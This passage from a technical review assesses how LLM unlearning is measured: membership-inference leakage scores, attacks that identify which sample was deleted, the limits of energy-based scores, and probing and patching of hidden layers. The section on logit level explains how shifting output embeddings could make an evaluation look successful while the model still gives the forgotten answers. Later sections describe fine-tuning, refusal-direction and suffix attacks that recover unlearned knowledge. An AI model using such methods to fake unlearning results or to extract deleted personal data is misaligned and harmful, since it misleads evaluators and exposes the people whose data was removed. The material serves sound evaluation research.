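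Even with well-matched groups, a single threshold for all samples can't separate familiarity from difficulty. A retained question with an obscure answer may have a higher energy than a forgotten question with a predictable one. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes population-level attacks, which typically use only the unlearned model's outputs to separate forget samples from unseen ones, from attacks that work example by example. The best-known per-example attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses reference models that did or didn't train on a given sample and checks which group the observed score fits better. This accounts for each sample's difficulty, but training enough reference models takes a great deal of compute for large language models. The log-probability gap is a partial correction that needs less compute, because it subtracts the original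 model's log-probability for the same answer.

### Why the target is not 1

When energy is used to separate forget samples from retain samples, a retrained model usually won't reach an AUROC of 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean perfect unlearning. The energies of the two groups will overlap because much of an answer is easy to predict even when the author is unknown, and some retained facts are hard to predict.

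Suppose the retrained model has an AUROC of 0.80. An unlearned model at 0.65 may still retain some of the forget samples, whereas one at 0.99 makes them stand out more than they would if it had never trained on them. The target is therefore 0.80, and a value above or below it counts against the unlearned model.

The target AUROC depends on the score. With the log-probability gap, even the retrained model may come close to 1, because training without the forget samples makes their exact answers much less likely and leaves the retain answers about as likely as before. An AUROC near 1 is therefore consistent with ordinary forgetting when the score is the gap, but might not be when the score is energy.

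If no retrained model is available, held-out samples can provide an approximate target. The unlearned model never trained on them, so its AUROC for held-out against retain samples estimates what its AUROC for forget against retain samples should be. The estimate is less reliable the more the held-out samples differ from the forget samples, and it fails if unlearning has also changed the model's energies on the held-out set.

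Lee and colleagues built the retrained model into MUSE's measure of privacy leakage. They begin with a membership inference score called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least likely tokens in a text. Like pooling the highest token energies, it focuses on the positions where the model is least sure. They compute the AUROC of this score for forget against held-out texts, once for the unlearned model and once for the retrained one. The leakage is the relative difference:

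$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}} \times 100.$$

On the News texts, the retrained model's AUROC was 0.47. The original model's was close to 0 because it scored nearly every forget article as more familiar than nearly every held-out one, which gives a leakage of almost -100. A large negative value means that the unlearned model still scores the forget texts as too familiar, and a large positive value means that it scores them as less familiar than texts it has never seen. One version of gradient ascent had a leakage of 108, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. *GROM* (2026) still uses the measure and reports -3.8 on News for its own method and more than 100 for NPO and GradDiff.

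Dividing by the retrained model's AUROC makes leakage values from different datasets hard to compare. The lowest possible value is always -100, but the highest is 113 when that AUROC is 0.47 and 67 when it is 0.60.

MUSE passes any score between -5 and 5. With a baseline AUROC of 0.47, a model passes if its AUROC is within about 0.024 of the baseline, or roughly 0.45 to 0.49. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.029 with 200 independent texts in each group. Some of that error cancels because both models are tested on the same texts, but a model could still fail a test of this size by chance. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that Min-K% Prob can be sensitive to how researchers split the data and may vary a lot between random samples.

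A leakage near zero doesn't guarantee a usable model. Of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tested on News, plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2. But the resulting model scored 0 on questions about the retain set, so its leakage was probably small because the damage had left it equally bad at predicting forget and held-out texts.

On Books, a plain gradient ascent model reproduced nothing from the novels and still scored -25, which MUSE labels as too little unlearning. This might be because the baseline, the retrained model's AUROC, was above 0.5. Lee and colleagues note that differences between forget and held-out texts can shift it away from 0.5. If the baseline were 0.625, for example, a collapsed model with an AUROC of 0.5 would score -20 even if it had kept none of the text.

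### When separation gives the deletion away

If forget samples stand out too much, they can reveal which data a provider deleted. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose records were used to train a diagnostic model. Anyone who learns that the records were in the training data can connect the patient with the disease. Evidence that the provider later deleted them reveals the same connection and also suggests that the patient asked for the deletion.

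*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest published evidence that attackers can identify individual forget samples. Across 258 unlearned models, the attacks identified the unlearned example with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), a student-project version of the same work, describes the experiments in detail. The researchers made Llama-2-7B unlearn a single question-answer pair, drawn from either TOFU or a dataset about real public figures. The attacker then received five questions without their answers and had to pick the one the model had unlearned, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

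| What the attacker uses | Correct, mixed topics | Correct, same topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Average loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Size of the gradients | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Ratio of gradients in added layers to those elsewhere | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradients measure how strongly each weight would change if the model trained on the question, and computing them requires access to the weights. The 99% result also depends on the unlearning method. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only small extra matrices added to the network, and the attack compares the gradients in those matrices with the gradients in the rest of the model. If a provider updates all the weights instead, the attack can't make this comparison, and the plain gradient attack's 35% to 41% is probably a better guide.

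The unlearning was also unusually intense, with 600 passes over a single pair, compared with 10 or fewer over the whole forget set in most of Tiwary and colleagues' runs. But the attacker didn't need a short list of candidates. The researchers used the 99% method first to find likely topics and then to search the questions in those topics, and they picked the right question out of 2,878 for 90% of 30 models.

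The loss-based attack is the closest of the four to an energy score, since both are computed from the logits, and it did no better than guessing. So these experiments show that unlearning leaves traces in the weights, but not that output scores reveal a deleted fact. Larger deletions may be easier to detect. When Mou and colleagues unlearned 20 pairs on one topic instead of a single pair, the correct question's lead in the gradient attack grew about twentyfold, and the loss-based attack also became more confident.

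Tiwary and colleagues tested what an outsider could detect only from the model's replies. Their detector gives a reply a high score if it resembles a refusal or repeats itself, and they measured how well the score separates questions about the forgotten authors from questions about the newly invented ones. They report the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, because an attacker can reverse a score that ranks the two groups in the wrong order. With 20 authors to forget, this distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across unlearning methods. The highest value corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87, so the replies alone can be enough to reveal a large deletion.

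Their results tables handle reversed scores differently, using $\min(2(1 - \text{AUROC}), 1)$, where 1 means no leakage. An AUROC of 0.39 therefore scores 1, although an attacker could reverse the rule and reach an AUROC of 0.61.

The same researchers also show that increasing the separation can increase the leakage. They took two unlearned models that had little separation between forget and retain answers and trained them further to widen the log-probability gap. The outsider's distance from 0.5 rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for one model and from 0.10 to 0.30 for the other, even though the outsider saw only the text.

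The provider therefore wants both strong separation, as evidence of deletion, and weak separation, to protect the person who requested it. Tiwary and colleagues respond that these two needs involve different comparisons. The provider has both the original and the unlearned model, and privately compares forget samples with retain samples. The outsider sees only the deployed model's replies and compares forgotten people with unknown ones. The first AUROC can be high while the second stays near 0.5, as long as the difference doesn't show in the text of the replies.

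That condition is hard to guarantee. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that simple classifiers can distinguish unlearned models from the originals using either their replies or their internal activations. An attacker could therefore learn that a model has unlearned something, though not which records were deleted. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* describes an attack that queries a model before and after unlearning to infer whether a given text was in the training data. Anyone can attempt this if the provider leaves the old version online.

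A provider that releases a model's weights can't keep the comparison private. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with the weights might use the widened gap to recover the data that a user had asked the provider to delete. They advise against using their method on openly released models without other safeguards.

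## Does a high energy score mean the fact is gone?

Yang and colleagues' case for energy as a measure of knowledge relies on three inferences, each of which can fail: a high score means the distribution over the vocabulary is flat, a flat distribution means the model has no answer, and having no answer means the fact is gone.

### The level of the logits

In a summary for general readers, Yang and colleagues describe free energy as a measure of how uniform the token distribution is. The logits (8, 8, 8, 8) are a counterexample. They give every token a probability of 0.25, yet their energy is -9.39, lower than the -8.00 of the confident logits (8, 1, 0, 0).

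Adding a constant $b$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^b$. This factor cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same, but the energy falls by $b$. The energy therefore depends on both the shape of the distribution and the overall level of the logits.

A correction removes the level. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they match. From the uniform distribution $U$ over $V$ tokens to the model's distribution $p$, it is

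$$\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log\frac{1/V}{p(v)} = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log p(v).$$

Each log-probability is the token's logit plus the energy, so the average log-probability is the mean logit $\bar{z}$ plus the energy. Substituting gives

$$\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -E - \bar{z} - \log V.$$

Adding $b$ to every logit raises both $-E$ and $\bar{z}$ by $b$, so the corrected score $-E - \bar{z}$ does not change. Unlike energy, this score is higher when the model is more confident.

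| Logits | Energy | Mean logit | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0, 0) | -8.00 | 2.25 | 4.37 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | -1.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (8, 8, 8, 8) | -9.39 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 0, -40) | -1.10 | -10.00 | 9.71 |

The last row shows a weakness of the correction. Three of the tokens are equally likely, but one extremely unlikely token pulls the mean down and makes the score the highest in the table. A single token couldn't do this in a vocabulary of 100,000, but if the logits of half the vocabulary dropped by 10, the score would rise by about 5, even if those tokens were already unlikely. Entropy and maximum softmax probability depend only on the probabilities, so they avoid the problem of level and are much less sensitive to unlikely tokens.

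The probabilities fix all the differences between logits, so any extra information in the energy score must come from the logits' overall level. Liu and colleagues rely on this level when they use energy on images, because they expect familiar images to have higher logits. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, trained a classifier as a joint model of images and labels, which improved its detection of unfamiliar images. Ordinary language models get no such training. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), who use logits to detect wrong answers in *Semantic Energy*, concede that logits resemble energies only because of how training starts and how developers regularise it. They attribute this to the training loss ignoring the scale of the logits, but the loss ignores only a constant added to every logit, since rescaling them changes the probabilities.

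The best reply is that the level may hardly vary within one model, in which case it would cancel out of any comparison between forget and retain samples. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give a formula for the level that makes this checkable. A language model computes each logit by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by a vector for that token, called its output embedding. The mean logit is therefore

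$$\bar{z} = \mu \cdot h,$$

where $\mu$ is the average output embedding. If $\mu$ were zero, the mean logit would be zero for every input. But standard training tends to push all the output embeddings in a common direction, so $\mu$ usually isn't zero, and the level can change from one question to the next.

In a study of training instability, Stollenwerk and colleagues measured mean logits in models of 16 million to 221 million parameters. In the runs prone to instability, the mean logit accounted for much of the size of the largest logits. That is a reason to take the mean logit seriously, but it doesn't show how much it varies between TOFU questions in a normally trained model with billions of parameters. There seem to be no published measurements of that variation.

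Some developers also control the level or size of the logits during training, which changes what energy can show:

- A technique called z-loss penalises the square of the logarithm of the softmax denominator. That logarithm is minus the energy, so the penalty pulls the energy towards zero. Training can satisfy it by shifting (8, 1, 0, 0) down by 8.00 and (0, 0, 0, 0) down by 1.39, after which both have an energy of zero and unchanged probabilities. The penalty is usually weak, but the stronger its effect, the less energy reveals about confidence. OLMo, an open family of models, uses it.
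- Gemma 2, a model from Google, squeezes every logit into the range from -30 to 30. This compresses the differences between very confident predictions.
- Centring subtracts $\mu$ from every output embedding after each training step. As *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also explains, the mean logit then stays at zero whatever the hidden state. In a centred model, minus the energy differs from the corrected score only by the constant $\log V$.

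The overall level of a model's logits has little to do with its behaviour. If a model has separate input and output embeddings and no cap on its logits, centring the output embeddings after training, by subtracting their mean $\mu$ from each one, can change the energies and therefore the AUROC without changing any probability or reply.

The same freedom lets someone artificially separate the energies of forget and retain samples. Adding a vector $w$ to every output embedding adds $w \cdot h$ to every logit and lowers the energy by the same amount. Someone could choose $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ tends to be larger for retain samples than for forget samples. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred samples, such a vector usually exists. The AUROC could then approach 1 while the model gave the same answers as before, including the ones it was supposed to forget.

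There is no sign that a pure shift, which adds the same amount to every logit and so changes the energy but not the probabilities, explains the separation that Yang and colleagues found between forget and retain samples. They trained models to raise the energy on forget samples, and a pure shift could satisfy that part of their training loss. But their 3-billion-parameter Llama model also had an extraction strength of only 0.04 on the forget answers, so its probabilities had changed too. For SatImp, energy gave much the same results as maximum softmax probability, which a shift cannot affect. The overall level of the logits therefore probably did little to distort the energy results there, but energy also added little to the simpler score.

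Comparisons between models are less reliable, because models differ in their usual range of energies. Yang and colleagues therefore derive the energy targets for training from the original model's logits at each token. If the original model's energy level is higher at some token, the target shifts with it, which corrects for the level as long as training doesn't change it.

Testers need little extra computation to check whether the overall level of the logits produces the separation, because they can calculate the mean logit and the entropy from the same logits as the energy. If the AUROC stays high with a score that ignores this level, such as entropy, the level isn't producing the separation.

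### Confidence without the fact

Removing the level leaves a measure of the model's confidence, which may be high even when its answer is false. Confidence can be high or low whether or not the model still holds the fact.

| | Fact still in the model | Fact gone from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sure (low energy) | States the fact, or gives a practised refusal or falsehood in its place | States a falsehood, or says "I don't know" fluently |
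| Unsure (high energy) | Produces disrupted output although the fact remains inside | Guesses, as a retrained model might |

A high energy score can mean that a model has lost the fact and is guessing, but a model that still holds the fact can also score high if it produces gibberish. A low score can mean that the model is stating the fact, or that it has lost the fact and now confidently gives a wrong answer, such as that Carmen Montenegro writes romance.

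Yang and colleagues interpret low energy in two ways. When the energy of some forget samples stays close to that of the retain samples, they take it as a sign that the model still partly holds the knowledge. They also often see the top probability fall and then rise again during training, and they interpret the rise as the model acquiring new, false knowledge that it states with confidence. They report that samples with poorly separated energies often produce invented or unstable answers, and count this as support for the score. But low energy doesn't show whether a model that invents an answer has lost the fact or still holds it and has been trained to prefer another answer.

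A fluent refusal causes a different problem, because it can have low energy even if the fact is gone. Suppose DPO has taught a model to reply "I'm not sure about that." If the model writes its own reply, most of the words after "I'm" are easy to predict, so the energy is low and a tester would count the fact as retained. If the tester instead feeds in the recorded answer, the model reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", which is not the beginning of a refusal. Energy at the next word may then be low because the model can still predict the genre.

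A confident falsehood has low energy, so it would pass Yang and colleagues' refusal filter and reach the user. They could reply that their training prevents this, because it penalises low energy on forget samples regardless of which word the model prefers. That is a reasonable reply for models trained on the score, but it doesn't help a tester who uses energy to judge NPO or gradient ascent, because neither method controls the energy.

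A model can lack a fact without having high energy. Yang and colleagues want unlearning to move the model towards an "unknown" state, in which it chooses words as if at random from the dictionary. A model retrained without the fact doesn't behave like that. After "writes in the genre of", it still predicts a genre, and it may give ten of them about the same probability.

Suppose a model that knows the answer gives one genre a logit of 20 and every other token in a vocabulary of 100,000 a logit of 0. A model that doesn't know the answer gives ten genres logits of 17.7 each and the rest 0. The energy is about -20.0 in both cases, because the ten smaller exponentials add up to about the same total as the one large one. The corrected score is also almost identical. The top probability, however, is nearly 1 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, and the entropy is about 0 for the first and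 2.3 for the second. Energy may therefore fail to distinguish knowing a fact from guessing among sensible answers, which TOFU's retrained model is meant to reveal.

Answer log-likelihood measures how much probability the model gives the true answer, so it falls both when the model confidently gives a false answer and when it guesses among ten genres. It also falls at the start of the answer when the model is more likely to refuse than to answer, though it may rise again once the model has been given enough of the true answer.

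The log-probability of the recorded word can fall even when the model still states the fact in other words. Suppose the first two tokens in a four-token vocabulary are "Historical", the recorded word, and "Period". Either can begin a correct answer, and the original logits are (8, 6, 0, 0). Unlearning lowers the logit of "Historical" to 0 and doesn't change the others. The log-probability of "Historical" drops from -0.13 to -6.0, which looks like thorough forgetting. But the model now gives "Period" a probability of 0.99, so it still states the fact. The energy rises only from -8.1 to -6.0, which in this case correctly suggests that the model still has an answer.

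Yang and colleagues criticise methods that suppress particular tokens because the probability taken from those tokens can go to other ways of stating the same fact. Testers can score several paraphrases, but they can't list every possible wording.

Energy and log-likelihood are therefore more useful together. If the log-likelihood has fallen sharply but the energy is still low, the model is now confident in a response other than the recorded wording. That response could be a falsehood, a refusal or a paraphrase, and someone has to read it to find out which. If both scores show a loss of confidence, a confident paraphrase is unlikely, but the model could still hold the fact.

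### A flat output can hide an intact fact

The logits come from the final step of the network, so a small change near that step can flatten them without removing anything that earlier layers computed. For example, multiplying the logits (8, 1, 0, 0) by 0.1 gives (0.8, 0.1, 0, 0). The energy rises from -8.00 to -1.67, close to the -1.39 of a uniform distribution, and the corrected score falls to 0.06. The true token is still the most likely one, so a model that always picks its most likely token would give the same answer as before, even though its energy suggests almost complete ignorance.

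RMU causes a less artificial disturbance. Call the random vector that it uses as its target at one layer $cu$, where $u$ is the direction and $c$ the size. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analysed what this does to the logits. They assume that the training succeeds, so the activation at every forget token is

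$$h = cu + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. The activation then carries almost no information about the preceding text. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers together, and $W$ for the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. A first-order approximation gives

$$z \approx W g(cu) + W J \epsilon,$$

where $J$ describes how sensitive the later layers are to small changes in the activation. If $\epsilon$ follows a normal distribution, so do the logits, centred on the fixed values $W g(cu)$.

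Dang and colleagues interpret this randomness as low confidence, which would explain why RMU models give wrong or nonsensical answers. But the derivation doesn't show that the logits become low or flat. If the fixed part contained one very high logit, the model would repeat that token with high confidence. If $\epsilon$ is small, the random part may also be small unless the later layers amplify it.

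The evidence for low confidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers ran Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 3,260 WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity before and after RMU. For each question, the model generated 30 tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and the researchers recorded the largest logit each time. After RMU, the largest logits clustered more tightly around a lower peak. The energy is usually close to minus the largest logit, so the energy probably rose.

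The largest logit depends on the overall level of the logits, just as energy does. RMU did not change $W$, but it changed the hidden states that $W$ multiplies, so part of the drop in the largest logit could be a change of level. A change of level can't explain the whole drop, because it would have left every answer the same, and accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity ones.

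The parts of the model that RMU left unchanged matter more for whether the fact is gone. Training updated only the target layer and the two before it. With layer 7 as the target, the layers before layer 5 process a question exactly as they did in the original model, so they still compute whatever they computed about the answer. The layers after layer 7 also keep their weights, but they now receive an almost constant input in place of the information they used to work with.

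The disturbance can come much later than layer 7. Ordinary RMU with a fixed $c$ worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31, where the original activations were already larger than $c$. Dang and colleagues therefore scaled the target to the size of the original activation, which lowered biology accuracy by a further 15.6 percentage points on average across the middle and later layers. So a model can fail the questions even when much of the network before the disturbance is unchanged.

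One defense of the score is that a fact is harmless if the later layers can't use it, which may be enough for someone who worries only about the model's output to users. RMU models have also resisted an attack that searches for a string of characters to make the model answer a forbidden question, but Dang and colleagues' explanation of this resistance doesn't require the knowledge to be gone. The attack uses gradients to find which characters would help, and those gradients are close to zero once the activations barely depend on the prompt. The disturbance that lowers the model's confidence therefore also blocks this kind of search, and neither effect shows whether the earlier layers still contain the fact.

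There is independent evidence that output scores miss information inside a model. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023), classifiers trained to recognise invented answers did better when they read the model's hidden activations than when they read its softmax output. Only tests on the hidden layers, such as probing and patching, can show whether a model still holds a particular unlearned fact that its output scores miss.

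### High energy in models that never unlearned anything

The energy score may also be high because the question is hard, the name is rare or many different sentences could come next. Researchers already use such scores to detect errors in ordinary language models. *E-LANG* (2022) used energy to help decide when a small model should pass an input to a larger one. More recent work applies related scores to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

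Ma and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped the answers that had the same meaning, and averaged the negative logit of each chosen token over the group. This score differs from the free energy but is close to it when one token dominates. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B with factual questions in Chinese and English. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from correct ones was between 0.75 and 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for a score based on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning.

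These results partly support Yang and colleagues' reading, since a model that lacks a fact does tend to have higher energy. However, high energy is more informative than low energy. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts 64% to 75% of the wrong ones. Energy above the threshold is therefore five to seven times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones, which makes it reasonable evidence that the model lacks the fact. Energy below the threshold is at most 1.5 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, so it is only weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

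The signal is weakest when the model is consistently wrong. On questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.67, and in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Confident false answers are therefore common even in models that have not been through unlearning.

Other results depend on the temperature or on which words are scored. *HalluField* (2025) measured changes in energy and entropy for three models and found higher values for hallucinated answers, but the temperature affected how well these measures separated true from false answers. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, use a discrepancy between energy values that arises during generation. They first locate the exact words that contain the answer, because their score gives false alarms on punctuation and on words at the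 start of a sentence. Yang and colleagues' pooling takes the five highest energies from anywhere in the answer, so it could include similar positions unrelated to the fact.

Comparing each sample's energy before and after unlearning removes much of the effect of hard questions and rare names, because these affect the original model too. It doesn't remove the effects of the unlearning training itself. According to the slides for *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, a detector based on logit confidence scored only 54.6% after models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, which the researchers describe as a decline. Unlearning also trains the model further, so it could weaken the link between energy and knowledge in a similar way. Testers can check for this on the retain set, where they know the true answers, by measuring how well energy still separates the unlearned model's wrong answers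 from its correct ones.

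## Can the fact still be found in the model's hidden layers?

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The energy score is calculated only from the last layer's hidden states, so it can miss a fact that earlier layers still encode.

Researchers look for such facts in two main ways. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the fact or some other property from the hidden states. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used probes early on, with a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Researchers also use activation patching, in which they copy hidden states from one run into another and measure how the answer changes.

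### What to compare a probe with

Training a probe requires examples with known answers, so the probe may learn the answers from those examples instead of finding them in the model. For example, a probe trained on 16 questions about Carmen Montenegro could learn that she writes historical fiction. It could then answer a new question about her genre just by detecting her name, which any model processes as part of the question.

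*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising its labels. Researchers replace the true labels with random ones, for example by giving each author a random genre, and train the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% on the real genres and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success may come from memorisation.

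However, accuracy on the random labels depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so it doesn't isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used hidden states from a network with random weights.

The retrained model is a better control for unlearning because it is given the same questions and names. If a probe finds the genre equally often in the retrained and unlearned models, the probe's success is not evidence that the unlearned model kept anything. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise argues that unlearning should change the hidden layers in the way retraining would.

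Even this comparison covers only the wordings that testers try. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that matched a retrained model on the phrasings used in training. On paraphrases, their scores differed from the level for a model that never learned the facts by an average of 2.82 nats, in the direction of remembering. If that is a difference in log-probability, they gave the forgotten facts about 17 times the probability that such a model would.

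### Moving hidden states into a model that knows the fact

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which doesn't require training a probe. It uses the original, retrained and unlearned models. Each model reads the question and the recorded answer, but the score counts only the words that carry the fact, such as "Historical Fiction" in "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction".

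In the first stage, the researchers run the original model but replace its hidden states at one layer with the retrained model's, only at the positions that predict "Historical" and "Fiction". The original model's later layers then finish the calculation. This usually lowers the average log-probability of the two words, and $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ is the size of the fall for layer $l$. The researchers repeat this for every layer and ignore layers where the fall is 0.05 or less.

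The second stage does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives a fall of $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. Dividing it by the first fall gives the share of the fact erased at that layer, limited to between 0 and 1. The score for a sample is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}.$$

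A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's hidden states are no more useful for predicting it than the retrained model's.

The original model might supply the fact itself, since it contains the fact and most of its hidden states are still in place. The first stage controls for this. If the later layers could supply the genre unaided, they would also do so with the retrained model's hidden states, and the layer would have little or no weight.

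Lee, Kim and Jo also tested models retrained with only part of the forget set left out. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, leaving out 10% of the forget set gave a score of 0.15, and leaving out half gave 0.50. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.10 and 0.46. A model retrained without any of the forget set scores 1 by definition, so that result adds no evidence.

The researchers then compared UDS with 19 other measures, extending the tests from *OpenUnlearning*. They ran these tests on 60 models, some with the knowledge and some without, and on 150 models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors. These 150 were made with eight methods: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, two kinds of refusal training, AltPO and UNDIAL. AltPO trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative answer, and UNDIAL trains it to match the original model's outputs with the true token's logit reduced. All the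 models were versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

The table shows some of the results. The stability score combines quantization and relearning. Unlike the *OpenUnlearning* version, it penalises unexpected changes in either direction. The logit lens applies the original model's output weights directly to each layer's hidden states. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same examples internally.

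| Measure | Ranks knowing above unknowing models | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Logit lens | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CKA | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Energy, entropy and maximum softmax probability were not among the 20 measures compared. Answer probability tied for fifth overall, and the eight membership inference scores ranked between fourth and fifteenth. All nine depend on the probability of the recorded answer, which energy doesn't use, so the comparison doesn't show where energy would rank.

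UDS ranked first in the test of knowledge, but none of the 60 models in that test had been through unlearning. Nobody knows for certain what an unlearned model retains, so the test can't confirm that UDS classifies such models correctly. A UDS threshold of 0.77 best separated the 60 models. When the researchers picked the best version of each unlearning method by the usual measures, only AltPO (0.82) and UNDIAL (0.87) scored above that threshold. RMU scored 0.67, NPO 0.62 and GradDiff 0.52.

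The RMU figure shows a problem with averaging over layers. RMU leaves the earliest layers unchanged, so their share erased is zero, but these layers may have little weight in the average. In one example, the weight was 0.05 at layer 7 and 1.71 at layer 15, the last layer. A model could therefore score close to 1 while its early layers stayed intact. Also, because the score is capped at 1, hidden states reduced to noise can score the same as those from which the fact was properly removed.

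The same example, from a model trained with DPO to refuse, shows why the logit lens and UDS can give different results. The answer, "historical fiction", was 80% erased according to the logit lens but 21% erased according to UDS. Applying the original model's output weights to the hidden states from layers 7 to 13 didn't recover the fact, but the original model's later layers could still use those states to produce the answer.

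At the last layer, however, patching lowered the log-probability by only 0.44, which left each word with about 65% of its original probability on average. The fact was therefore easy to recover from the last layer once the model had read the recorded answer up to the genre. A simple check of answer probability might have found it too, unless unlearning had also changed the model's output weights.

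Erasure can also vary between question types within one model. A model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of "yes", which changes deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that "yes" comes at the start of the answer, where the model has learned to begin its refusal. A book title comes later, after recorded words that don't look like a refusal.

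Testers who don't have a retrained model can run the second stage alone. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full test (rank correlation 0.994), but it loses the 0-to-1 scale that makes a single score meaningful.

### Information shared before and after unlearning

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether the hidden states reveal that a sample belongs to the forget set, which is different from testing whether they contain the fact.

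Information is measured in bits. If half the samples are in the forget set, knowing whether a given sample is in it provides one bit. The information in the original model's hidden states consists of residual knowledge, which the unlearned model's hidden states also contain, and unlearned knowledge, which only the original's contain.

To estimate the residual knowledge, the researchers train one linear probe on each model's final hidden layer. Both probes predict whether a sample is in the forget set, and they are penalized for disagreeing. The estimate is the uncertainty about the label before using the probes, minus their average loss. It is a lower bound, because better probes might find more.

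The table gives the results on TOFU for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Residual (bits) | Unlearned (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 0.002 | not given | |

By definition, the sum is the information in the original model, so it should be the same for every method. But it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, so the figures are only rough. The ranking is more credible because it was the same for Gemma and Qwen models.

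The retrained model's near-zero score suggests that the probes aren't simply recognising authors' names. But the original model trained on the forget and retain samples in the same way, so a probe that separates them in that model probably relies on their content, including the names. The retrained model processes the same content, so it isn't clear why its score is near zero.

RMU's low score also doesn't show what earlier layers retain. The probes read only the final layer, which comes after the layers that RMU disrupts.

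Goel and colleagues then tested whether models with more residual knowledge are more vulnerable to two attacks that recover forgotten material. One fine-tunes the model on a few harmless samples, and the other removes a direction linked to refusal from its hidden states. They report that residual knowledge correlates with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. The correlations for Min-K%++, a membership inference score, were lower, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. If these are Pearson correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. The link may arise because weak unlearning leaves a model easier both to probe and to attack, even if the attacks don't use the information that the probes found.

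The researchers also use the probes to decide when a deployed model should decline to answer. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models' probes assign to "forget", the risk score is

$$\text{Risk} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|).$$

A question about one forgotten author had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, which gave a risk of 0.82. Another question had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17, and its risk was 0.12 because the gap between them suggests that unlearning had worked. The model declines to answer when the risk exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of 0.48 worked best.

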